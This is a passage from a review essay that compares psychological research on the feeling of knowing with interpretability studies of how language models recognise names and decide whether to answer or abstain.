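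Koriat also tested whether the ratings contained any information beyond the number of letters. Across all 30 students, the gamma between ratings and recognition averaged .55. He then predicted recognition from the number of letters alone, treating three or four letters as a "yes" and two or fewer as a "no". The gamma was .58, excluding three students who never reported fewer than three letters. For the remaining 27, the gamma for the ratings was .51.

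An outsider who knew only how many letters a student had reported could therefore predict recognition about as well as the student could. If students could inspect the stored string directly, they should have predicted better than the outsider. Nelson and Narens had earlier found that people predict their own recognition better than observers who watch them try to recall the answers, which might suggest privileged access. Koriat suggests that people's only advantage over the observers is knowing how much has come to mind, and how easily.

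People can tell right fragments from wrong ones to some extent. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 89 if all four were right and 82 if any were wrong. With three letters, the averages were 65 and 55. Koriat attributes these differences to ease of recall. In a second experiment, he had 24 students memorise five-letter strings and timed how soon they began to report them. They started sooner when all their letters were right, and they gave higher ratings when they started sooner, even when he held the number of letters constant (43 against 39). Speed could therefore give people an indirect clue to accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any sensitivity to accuracy to ease of recall.

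The fragments that come to mind can include a sense of whether a word's meaning is good or bad. In a third experiment, Koriat taught 24 students the Hebrew meanings of 48 invented "Somali" words. Half of the meanings were pleasant and half unpleasant. When students couldn't recall a meaning, they said whether it was good or bad, or that they had no clear impression, and then rated their chance of recognising it. Their ratings averaged 50% when their impression was right, 47% when it was wrong and 35% when they had none. The difference between right and wrong impressions was not statistically significant. The ratings hardly predicted recognition in this experiment. Students recognised 61% of the meanings they had rated above their own median and 57% of the others.

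In the letter experiments, students recalled the latest string rather than answering an ordinary question, so the familiarity of a cue can't easily explain the results. For the same reason, the experiments don't show what happens when someone hears a question about a familiar name. Students also reported their letters before giving a rating, so those who had reported a lot may have felt obliged to sound confident, as Koriat later acknowledged.

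### Questions that attract wrong answers

Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, turned to general knowledge. If the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind, it should be a good guide for questions that mostly bring right answers to mind and a poor one for questions that mostly bring wrong ones. He gave 36 students 95 questions, including many that he expected to attract wrong answers, and worked out two scores for each. If *N* students see a question, *C* of them answer it correctly and *W* answer it wrongly, then

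accessibility = (*C* + *W*) / *N*

output-bound accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W*).

For example, 14 of the 36 students named someone as the first Roman emperor, but none of them named Augustus. The question therefore has an accessibility of 39% and an output-bound accuracy of zero. Only six students gave an original surname for Bob Dylan, but all six said Zimmerman, so that question has an accessibility of 17% and an output-bound accuracy of 100%. Koriat called a question deceptive if most of the answers given to it were wrong. There were 37 deceptive questions, 52 with mostly right answers, and six with as many right answers as wrong ones.

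Students rated their chance of recognising the correct answer among four options, whether or not they had given an answer. The ratings averaged 95% after correct answers, 84% after wrong answers (commission errors) and 59% after no answer (omission errors). Earlier researchers had also found higher judgments after commission errors than after omission errors. This difference is weak evidence for the accessibility account. The account explains it easily, since a complete answer is the most that a search can produce, but people who have just given an answer they believe will expect to recognise it whatever the feeling of knowing depends on.

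The students who gave no answer provide a better test. Koriat assumed that a question many people answer also brings more fragments to mind in people who can't answer it. Students who left a question blank gave higher ratings if other students had often answered it, even when he compared sets of questions with similar output-bound accuracy (the share of given answers that were right). But they were not reliably better at recognising the answers to those questions (50% against 44%). For blank responses, the gamma correlation between ratings and recognition was .50 on questions with mostly right answers and −.05 on deceptive questions, not reliably different from zero.

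In a second experiment, 30 students had five seconds to give a rating and were told not to search deliberately. The recognition test had two options, so guessing would score 50%. Koriat matched the deceptive questions with questions that drew about as many answers, most of them correct, and added questions that hardly anyone tried to answer. He analysed only the trials on which students had given no answer.

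| Answers the questions attract | Average rating | Answers recognised | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 76% | 73% | .31 |
| Mostly wrong (deceptive) | 76% | 44% | −.18 |
| Very few | 59% | 45% | .02 |

Students were as confident about the deceptive questions as about the matched ones, though they did far worse on the deceptive ones. They recognised about as many answers to the deceptive questions as to the rarely answered ones, but were much more confident about the deceptive ones. Within the deceptive set, the gamma was negative, so the more confident students felt, the less likely they were to recognise the answer. This was true of 24 of the 30 students.

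However, the negative correlation appeared in only one of Koriat's three experiments. In the other two, confidence about deceptive questions had no reliable relation to recognition. The design of the second test probably contributed to the negative correlation, since Koriat chose the wrong option from the most common wrong answers. A student with a vague sense of "Sydney" would have had to choose between Canberra and Sydney, not between Canberra and a name that had never occurred to her. The firmer result is that people's confidence about deceptive questions is not a useful guide to whether they will recognize the answer.

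Koriat thinks extra time may also matter. Someone who has lived in Canberra has good reason to be confident about the capital of Australia, and with enough time she may consider what she remembers as well as how much. He expects people to weigh their memories this way late in a search. Early on, they seem to pay little attention to whether the things that come to mind agree. Students' quick ratings were almost the same for deceptive questions that attracted up to three different wrong answers as for those that attracted four or more (both round to 78%). If the students had been weighing the evidence, they should have been less sure when the candidates conflicted.

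Koriat ran a third experiment to check the assumption about fragments. He gave 18 students 30 seconds per question and asked them to write down anything they could recall about a missing answer, such as its letters, its number of syllables or words that sounded like it. When students couldn't give an answer, they listed an average of 0.38 pieces of information for both the deceptive questions and the matched ones, and 0.17 for the rarely answered ones. Their ratings averaged 70% when they listed something and 59% when they listed nothing.

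This supports the assumption but doesn't account for the whole effect. Even when students wrote nothing down, they gave higher ratings to questions that other people often answered. Koriat explains this by saying that people have more fragments than they can put into words. But questions that many people try to answer are also likely to be about familiar things, so familiarity could explain the remaining difference equally well. It could also explain the quick ratings in the second experiment. Koriat argues that those ratings can't come from a stage before retrieval, because he could predict them from the answers of students who had had time to search. That doesn't follow if people answer questions about familiar things more often.

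### What a primed cue does

The priming experiments have the reverse problem, because a primed cue may also bring more to mind, as seems to have happened in Metcalfe and colleagues' fourth experiment. Koriat and Levy-Sadot give another example, from a 1985 study by Brown and Bradley. People felt more confident of recognising the capital of an American state after seeing the names of other cities in that state. Those names might have made the state seem more familiar, or supplied candidates for the answer.

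The accessibility account is also consistent with the finding that priming the answer usually did little to raise the feeling of knowing. That finding counts against the idea that people detect parts of the correct answer, which Koriat never held. On his account, priming an answer should raise the feeling of knowing only if the question then brings more to mind. Seeing the word "Canberra" in a list may not have that effect, because it may not strengthen the link between "Canberra" and "the capital of Australia". Koriat says that an experimenter who wants a question to bring more to mind would do better to manipulate the question than the answer.

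The best reply from the cue-familiarity side is probably the arithmetic experiment by Schunn and colleagues, in which the blanked showings raised the feeling of knowing without giving people an answer to associate with the problem. Koriat could respond that a familiar problem brings other things to mind, such as a memory of having seen it before. But if "what comes to mind" includes the sense of having met the question before, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. Koriat considered this possibility himself. Perhaps a cue feels familiar because things come to mind easily when people see it, in which case the two accounts describe the same process. Alternatively, the feeling of knowing might depend on familiarity at the start of a search and later on what the search finds.

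### Familiarity first, then fragments

Koriat and Levy-Sadot developed this last idea into a two-stage account. They begin with a question Koriat had asked Israeli students, "In which US state is Yale University?" None knew that it is in Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognising the right one at .45 on average. The actual figure was .08, well below the .25 expected from guessing among four options.

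Another group of students was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in. Nobody offered an answer, and the students rightly felt that they didn't know. This question has the same 50 possible answers as the one about Yale, and both groups could presumably name the same number of states. The difference seems to be that Yale is a famous name, so the students asked about it started going through the states to find it, while the College of William and Mary meant nothing to the other group, so they didn't start searching.

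Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that the familiarity of a question produces an early feeling of knowing, as Reder argued, and also determines whether people go on to search their memory. If the question seems unfamiliar, people stop and say that they don't know. If it seems familiar enough, they search, and whatever comes to mind adds to the feeling, whether or not it is correct. Later, they may examine what they have found and reason about it.

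Suppose a question asks for a member of some category, such as composers. If this view is right, a large category should produce a stronger feeling of knowing than a small one, because it offers more candidates to think of. This should happen mainly when the question is about something familiar. If it isn't, people won't search the category, and its size should hardly matter.

To test this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot wrote questions in sets of four. One set asked who composed and who choreographed the ballet "Swan Lake", and then asked the same about a much less famous ballet, "The Legend of Joseph". They chose the sets using responses from 30 other students. Half of these students rated how familiar the subjects were, and on average they gave the familiar ones 9.0 out of 10 and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. The other half had 40 seconds to list members of each category, such as composers or choreographers,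 and named about seven for the large categories and two for the small ones.

Forty students then saw half of the 72 questions each. They tried to answer every question and rated their chance of picking the right answer from four options, with 25% as the lowest rating because guessing would achieve that much. Ratings averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. The ratings for each type of question follow from the published averages and test statistics:

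| Subject | Category | Example | Average rating | Answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Large | Composer of "Swan Lake" | 55% | 31% |
| Familiar | Small | Choreographer of "Swan Lake" | 43% | 27% |
| Unfamiliar | Large | Composer of "The Legend of Joseph" | 34% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar | Small | Choreographer of "The Legend of Joseph" | 32% | 32% |

A larger category raised the ratings by about 12 points when the subject was familiar and by about 2 when it wasn't, much as the two-stage account predicts. The ratings had little relation to what students could recognise. Overall, the students picked the right answer 28% of the time, barely better than guessing.

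People know more composers than choreographers, so they might reasonably expect to recognise a composer's name. This more ordinary explanation can't account for the effect of category size on its own, because it applies equally to "The Legend of Joseph", where category size made almost no difference.

Trace access is another possible explanation, because students were also more likely to recall the right answer to familiar questions with large categories. To address this, Koriat and Levy-Sadot looked at eight sets of questions for which nobody had recalled any right answers, and found the same pattern in the ratings. The pattern also held, somewhat more weakly, when they left out every trial on which a student had given an answer. Students answered only 12% of the time, and their ratings averaged 77% when they did, compared with 37% when they left the question blank.

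The experiment is less successful at isolating familiarity. The priming experiments had made subjects more familiar, but Koriat and Levy-Sadot chose subjects that were already familiar, and people usually know something about those. "Swan Lake" may bring to mind a tune, a story and a performance, none of which could be the name of its choreographer. The raters were told to judge how familiar each name sounded even if they knew nothing about it, but that doesn't remove the associations. The 16-point difference between familiar and unfamiliar subjects could therefore come partly from what they brought to mind. Much the same doubt arises with language models, since a model usually has facts about the names it recognises.

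At least one study found a different pattern. In experiments that Schwartz and Smith published in 1997, people learned varying amounts about imaginary animals and later tried to recall the animals' names. They more often had a name on the tip of the tongue if they had learned more about the animal, but only when the cue was unfamiliar. Koriat and Levy-Sadot found the opposite and couldn't explain the discrepancy. Schwartz and Smith were studying tip-of-the-tongue states, which may not follow the same rules as feeling-of-knowing ratings. Also, pictures of the animals had an effect, but details of their diet and size did not.

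### Testing the order

The two-stage account also predicts that familiarity, but not category size, should affect judgments people make before they have had a chance to search. Koriat and Levy-Sadot tested this with 60 students in Experiment 2A. Students decided whether each question should count towards their score in a later two-option test. They would gain a point for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer. Half of the students had to decide as soon as they had read the question, and a tone sounded if they took longer than four seconds. The other half had to think about the question for ten seconds first.

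In Experiment 2B, 20 more students decided under greater time pressure. Reder had suggested this experiment. A four-second limit might have left time for a search on some trials, and that search, rather than the first stage, could have produced an effect of category size. Instead of hearing a tone, students saw how long they had taken after each question and tried to beat that time on the next one. Including the time to read the question, they took an average of 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for the immediate group in Experiment 2A.

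| Share of questions students chose to count | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Large category | Small category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A, after ten seconds | 70% | 28% | 57% | 40% |
| 2A, immediately | 60% | 22% | 48% | 35% |
| 2B, faster still | 68% | 35% | 55% | 48% |

Familiarity had a large effect at every speed. But category size also had an effect at every speed, even though it was predicted to have little or none when students answered immediately.

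Koriat and Levy-Sadot find some support for their account in how the two influences combined. Among students who waited ten seconds, category size mattered more for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones, as in the first experiment. Among those who answered immediately, this difference was not statistically significant. These results don't show that the pattern needs time to develop, because the three-way interaction between timing, familiarity and category size, which tests whether the pattern differed between the two groups, was not significant in Experiment 2A. Even in the group that waited, the pattern was significant across students but not across questions, so it may depend on the particular questions they used.

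The response times in Experiment 2A fit the idea of two separate influences somewhat better. Students who answered immediately were quicker to say "yes" when the subject was familiar (2.1 seconds against 2.4) and, if anything, slower to say "no". A large category made them slower to say "no" and probably slower to say "yes". So familiarity pushed students towards "yes", whereas a large category seems to have given them more to consider before giving either answer. The times in Experiment 2B showed similar but weaker tendencies, most of which were not significant.

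To explain the early effect of category size, Koriat and Levy-Sadot divide accessibility into two kinds. Some material comes to mind automatically as people read a question, whether or not the subject is familiar. Other material, mainly candidate answers, comes only from a deliberate search. Large categories would produce more of both. This explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it removes much of the original difference between the stages. If associations already contribute while people are reading, even the quickest judgment may depend partly on what comes to mind. There is strong evidence that familiarity has an early influence, but only weak evidence that it acts alone at first and that fragments matter only afterwards.

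Later work extended the question to things that are neither the cue nor the answer. In the first of two experiments in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* (Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues, 2016), 42 students studied 60 pairs of words, each shown over its own photograph of a landscape, building or animal. They then saw one word of each pair and tried to recall the other. The word appeared over its original photograph, a photograph from a different pair, or one they had never seen. When students couldn't recall the missing word, they rated their chance of recognising it.

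In both experiments, students were more confident when the background was a photograph they had seen with another pair than when it was new, though the familiar photograph gave no information about the missing word. They were most confident when the background was the original photograph. Neither kind of familiar background made their judgments more accurate. A familiar background also affected how long they searched before giving up, but restoring the original photograph had no further effect.

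Hanczakowski and colleagues conclude that the feeling of knowing reflects the total amount of information people retrieve about the cue, the answer and the setting. This is close to Koriat's view. The original photograph could have helped by reminding students either of part of the missing word or of the occasion on which they saw the cue. Recalling part of the word should have made their judgments more accurate, but accuracy did not improve, so the second explanation seems more likely. But the effect of a photograph from a different pair fits the cue-familiarity account at least as well, if people can mistake the familiarity of a background for the familiarity of the question.

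## The view that name recognition in models works like cue familiarity

Researchers can put a name in a question to a language model and record the model's internal activity at every token. Two research groups have used this method to look for signs of recognition. They found features that respond differently depending on whether the model has facts about the name, and they showed that changing these features can change whether the model answers. On the most favourable reading, the features do for a model what familiarity does for a person in Reder's account, because they depend on the name in the question and influence whether the model answers or says that it doesn't know.

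### Finding the features

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used the model's answers to sort names into those it had facts about and those it didn't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database. They gave the base model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and compared its continuation with the database.

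Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest. "Known" therefore means that the model could supply facts about the name, which is a stronger condition than the name having appeared often in its training data.

Next, they ran a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity at the last token of each name, where the model has just taken in the whole of it. For each latent, they worked out *f*, the share of names on which it was active, separately for known and unknown names. The separation score of a latent that might detect unknown names is

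*s*(unknown) = *f*(unknown) − *f*(known).

The score for a latent that might detect unknown names is the percentage of unknown players it responds to minus the percentage of known ones, so a latent that responds to 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores .60. For a latent that might detect known names, the score is the known percentage minus the unknown percentage.

A latent could also score well on players but poorly on songs. Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs, and chose the one whose lowest score was highest. For example, a hypothetical latent that scored .90 on players and .20 on songs would lose to one that scored .50 on all four. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of the tokens in random text, since it would probably be responding to something other than names.

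In the smaller Gemma model, which has about two billion parameters, the top known-entity latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity latent responds to the altered names "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" (the real film is "12 Angry Men").

Most of each name in these near misses is familiar. In Reder and Ritter's experiment, familiar numbers with a new operator were enough to mislead people, but in these examples the model's features responded to the change. Ferrando and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, though, and don't report how often the features misclassify near misses, so the examples aren't enough to conclude that models are less prone to this error than people.

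Names too new for the model to have learned give a fairer test. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model.

| Model | Known-entity latent active | Unknown-entity latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features responded in the expected direction in all three models, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-entity latent failed to activate on almost half of the new songs. Some of the titles may also have belonged to older songs or appeared elsewhere in the training data.

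A simpler explanation is that the latents respond to how predictable the words are, since the last word of a famous title is easier to predict from the words before it than the last word of an invented one. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by comparing the latents' activity with the probability the model had given to each token in ordinary web text. The correlations were close to zero. The largest was .067, for the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that predictability can't explain the latents by itself.

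That is probably right for the unknown-entity latent, whose correlation in the same model was zero to three decimal places. The known-entity latent's correlation of .067 is less reassuring than it looks, because that latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and something so rare can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all of them. If the latent were simply on or off, a correlation of .067 would mean that the tokens it responds to are, on average, nearly a standard deviation more predictable than the rest. The latent may well be responding partly to predictability. This wouldn't weaken the comparison with people much, since fluency may be part of familiarity in people too, as Paynter and colleagues suggest.

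### Changing what the model does

Ferrando and colleagues took the features from the base model and tested whether they also affect the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They steered the chat model by adding a vector at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. At the strengths they used, 400 to 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the one it was added to.

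The unaltered Gemma 2 2B declined to answer some of the 100 questions about unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost every time, for all four kinds of name. With the feature added, it also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. For comparison, they added ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength.

Adding the known-entity feature had a much smaller effect. In one example, the unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, and the steered model made up an answer. Over the 100 questions, however, refusals fell only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B they didn't fall at all. The comparison with people depends most on this weaker result, because the equivalent of priming a cue is to make an unknown name register as known and get more answers.

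Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction by altering the model's weights so that no layer could write anything along it, and refusals fell a great deal. Removing a signal gives better evidence than adding a huge one that the model was using something along that direction, although other information may share that direction.

The model's answer depended on the strength of the push. The model had no facts about the player Leo Barnhorst, but when asked where he was born, the unaltered version answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it replied that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, still within the range that Ferrando and colleagues used, it described him as a professional soccer player. By 800 it was getting his name wrong, calling him Leo Barnhart.

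Declining to answer is only an indirect sign of how a model judges its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues also asked for the judgment directly, with questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The answers are about as close as a model comes to the ratings that psychologists collect. Adding the unknown-entity feature to questions about known names weakened the model's preference for "yes", and adding the known-entity feature to questions about unknown names strengthened it slightly. The features therefore affect what the model reports about its knowledge, but they don't make the reports accurate, since the unaltered model already leaned towards "yes" for names it had no facts about.

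### Declining as the default

The second group, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement for parts of the model out of 30 million features and used it to trace which features raise or lower the activity of others on a given prompt. They then tested the resulting diagram by changing the same features in the real model. They report that the method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from that quarter.

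Lindsey and colleagues made up a person named Michael Batkin and gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue. Haiku continued with "pickleball". When they asked Haiku, in its role as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. They wanted to know what stops the assistant from saying "pickleball".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant says it lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. A second group of features, which responds to unfamiliar names, activates it more strongly. In the case of the unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin", the parts of the name and a feature for first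 names in general both activate this second group, so it also seems to come on whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses it.

When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups. Other features push the model to name a sport, and with those groups suppressed, it answers "Basketball".

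This arrangement closely resembles the cue-familiarity account of why people can say "don't know" so quickly. Haiku declines to answer unless something in the question is familiar enough to prevent it, so it doesn't need evidence that it lacks the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by boosting the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. Haiku then named a sport, apparently at random, and the sports included chess. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same research, reports that the model answered "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess.

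The odd choice of sport is good evidence for the comparison with cue familiarity. If the boosted features had carried facts about an athlete, the answers should have leaned towards that athlete's sport. The features seem instead to have removed whatever was stopping the model from answering, without supplying any such facts. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar experiment that boosted features for Michael Jordan on the Batkin prompt. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 12.5% at double strength, and the output became incoherent at five times. This experiment is less informative because its features carried information about Jordan's sport, so the result can't separate recognising a name from recalling facts about it.

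Other interventions worked less well. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan only sometimes made Haiku express uncertainty, with replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Boosting the "unknown name" features on that question didn't make it decline to answer. This may be because Jordan's own features were still active and suppressing the "can't answer" group, but Lindsey and colleagues don't establish the reason. They also had to push features well beyond their levels on the original prompts to get interesting effects. They conclude that the features and connections they found "capture only a part of the story".

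### A familiar name and a missing fact

Lindsey and colleagues also found a mistake that Haiku made without any interference. They asked it to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same thing about Josh Batson, a co-author of theirs who is much less famous, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

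On the Batson question, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features were active, but the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were not. When Lindsey and colleagues activated those "known answer" features, Haiku invented a paper for Batson, and the effect grew as the activation increased. On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" features were already active, but more weakly than on the Jordan question. When the researchers suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became substantially stronger, and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

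Koriat's questions to his students about Yale and the College of William and Mary follow the same pattern. Both the students and Haiku lacked the facts they were asked for, and they gave wrong answers only when the name was famous. Haiku's weak "known answer" features would correspond to whatever made the students feel that they ought to know where Yale is.

The Karpathy case may be weak support for the comparison, because Haiku knew more about him than his name. Anthropic says the error can happen when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, but this case doesn't show that. Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's choice of paper by its knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning. Haiku lacked the particular fact but had plenty of related ones, and these might have activated the "known answer" features as easily as the name alone.

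It is also a single case. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for errors of this kind in the answers that Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model gave to 12,293 questions. One example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts about him often mention. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed the error as "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise.

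Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors were more common for more famous subjects, with fame measured by traffic to their Wikipedia pages.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least viewed | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most viewed | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues then trained a model to decline questions that had produced errors, while leaving its correct answers unchanged. It learned to decline 82% of such questions when trained on unassociated errors, which involve unfamiliar subjects, but only 33% when trained on associated errors, which involve well-known ones. If abstention depended on detecting the answer, the subject's familiarity should have made much less difference.

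### Other models, and gentler interventions

Later studies have found the recognition signal in many models. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, which is roughly thirteen times the size of the smaller Gemma. The best latent separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of .81, meaning a randomly chosen known name would score higher than a randomly chosen unknown one 81% of the time.

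Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones in Gemma 2 2B. They also separated common real things from obscure ones almost perfectly, so the signal varies by degree, as familiarity does in people. The weak activity of the "known answer" features for Karpathy fits this pattern.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) gives a clearer example of familiarity without facts. At every size of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, the models' internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names with an AUROC between .94 and .98. But the smallest model was not reliable about any of 42 familiar athletes, and the largest was reliable about only 19. Recognition appeared at smaller model sizes than reliable factual knowledge did, as one would expect if the two are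 separate.

The Bielik models hardly used the signal, however, and said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. Declining also isn't the default in every model, and Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked it 784 questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all the questions about such events named a year. Its decision still depended on the question, but probably on the date. Both results suggest that a recognition signal doesn't make a model decline until further training connects the two, and that the connection Lindsey and colleagues traced in Haiku is one of several possible ones.

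Kazei found that the willingness to answer could change separately from the answers. Pushing Qwen's activity away from refusal turned most of its refusals into invented answers and left its correct answers intact. Pushing it toward refusal made nearly all the invented answers begin like refusals, though only about a third became refusals. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also found directions in a model's activity linked to invented facts about unknown names, and could change the model's behaviour by steering along them.

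Steering single recognition features has been less effective. Vicentino found that steering one had no effect on when the model declined to answer. Removing 200 features did have an effect, but it also damaged the model's recall. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to none. Galeone and colleagues multiplied a feature that responds to invented names by up to 50 without producing any more refusals.

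Che and Li (2026) ran the most careful test of the original features in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstention in Gemma 2 2B rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name, setting it near the top of the range it reaches on ordinary text. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they instead set the latent at that token to the extreme value that steering produces, abstention rose by 12 points. Most of the published effect therefore seems to come from pushing the model into states it never reaches by itself.

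Che and Li also paired questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones and swapped the value of a feature between them. They did this with the two published latents and with a direction computed as the difference between the model's average activity on known names and on unknown names. Before any swap, Gemma abstained more often on the unknown names by 28 points, and Llama 3.1 8B by 45. The table gives the share of that gap that each swap accounts for.

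| What they swapped | Known name given the unknown name's value | Unknown name given the known name's value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Average direction, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Average direction, Llama | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent had an effect distinguishable from zero. The average directions had much larger effects, but a different swap mattered more in each model. In Llama, making a known name register as unknown produced nearly the usual level of abstention, while the reverse swap did almost nothing. In Gemma, making an unknown name register as known removed about 17 of the 28 points.

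The Gemma result is the closest thing in a model to priming a cue. Replacing one number at one token with another naturally occurring value makes the model more willing to answer questions about names it has no facts about. One number can't contain a person's birthplace, so the swap can't be supplying the answer. The number could still reflect how much the model knows about the person, in which case it would measure content rather than familiarity. The small effect in Llama is a problem for the comparison, though Che and Li point out that later parts of a model can compensate for a change at a single token.

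Another of their results seems to count against the published features but fits the comparison fairly well. A model answers questions about the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" more accurately when they use that name than when they use its rare abbreviation, "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11 points. Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the rare one recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none. So the latent doesn't make facts available, just as rating a cue beforehand didn't improve recall in Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments.

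These studies provide strong evidence that models detect whether a name is familiar, and reasonable evidence that this affects whether they answer, but the single features that first drew attention don't explain that effect. With that correction, the proposed correspondences are as follows.

| In people | Proposed counterpart in models | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The name in the question | Well, though a date can also serve as the cue |
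| Target | The fact the question asks for | Well |
| Cue familiarity | Activity that separates known from unknown names | Well as a signal, but the "known" names are ones the model has facts about |
| Quick "don't know" to an unfamiliar question | "Can't answer" features that nothing suppresses | Well in Claude 3.5 Haiku; some small models answer by default |
| Priming the cue | Making an unknown name register as known | Partly: a clear effect in Gemma, very little in Llama |
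| Feeling-of-knowing rating | Reply to "Are you sure you know…?" | Poorly, because the model leans towards "yes" anyway |
| Wrong answer to a familiar question, such as Yale's state | The paper credited to Karpathy | Well, but the model also had related facts |
| Judgment after a failed attempt at recall, as in Hart's procedure | None proposed | The model simply answers or declines |

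## The view that models judge by the content that comes up

The names that Ferrando and colleagues counted as known were ones the model had facts about, so their recognition signal may reflect how much the model can produce about a name. In that case, the better human comparison is Koriat's accessibility account, in which people judge whether they know something by what comes to mind, correct or not. A model's "I know" would then depend on how easily the whole question brings up a possible answer.

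The two readings often make the same predictions, because models can usually produce more content about names that appear often in their training data. They differ when the name stays the same but the available content changes, because only the content reading clearly predicts a different judgment. They also differ when every name is unknown, because a pure name-recognition reading predicts that the model will decline about equally often regardless of what it is asked about them.

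### Wrong answers that agree

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked a model whether it could answer a question correctly, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as the next token:

*J* = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If "yes" has a probability of .30 and "no" a probability of .20, *J* is .30/(.30 + .20), or .60. Dividing by the sum corrects for the probability the model gives to other words. The score resembles the ratings in Hart's procedure, except that it doesn't follow a failed attempt to recall the answer.

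Fu and colleagues had trained the model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to make this judgment. They taught it new facts, saved copies of it as it learned, and trained an added component so that *J* would match whether each copy could answer the question.

They then took 5,000 trivia questions, sampled 16 answers to each, and kept the 1,149 questions for which all 16 answers were wrong. For each of these questions, they calculated the share of samples that gave the most common wrong answer.

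| Share of samples giving the most common wrong answer | Questions | Average *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 840 | .41 |
| 20–40% | 178 | .49 |
| 40–60% | 71 | .57 |
| 60–80% | 29 | .59 |
| 80–100% | 31 | .81 |

The model was wrong every time in all five groups, but *J* rose as its wrong answers agreed more with each other. This resembles Koriat's letter experiment, in which students gave higher ratings when they had reported more wrong letters.

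The relationship is weak, though, with a rank correlation of only .24 between agreement and *J*, and the figure of .81 comes from 31 questions. Agreement also differs from the amount that comes to mind. A model that gives 16 different answers has more candidates than one that gives the same answer 16 times, but its *J* tends to be lower. The result therefore fits the part of Koriat's account about how easily an answer comes to mind better than the part about how much comes to mind.

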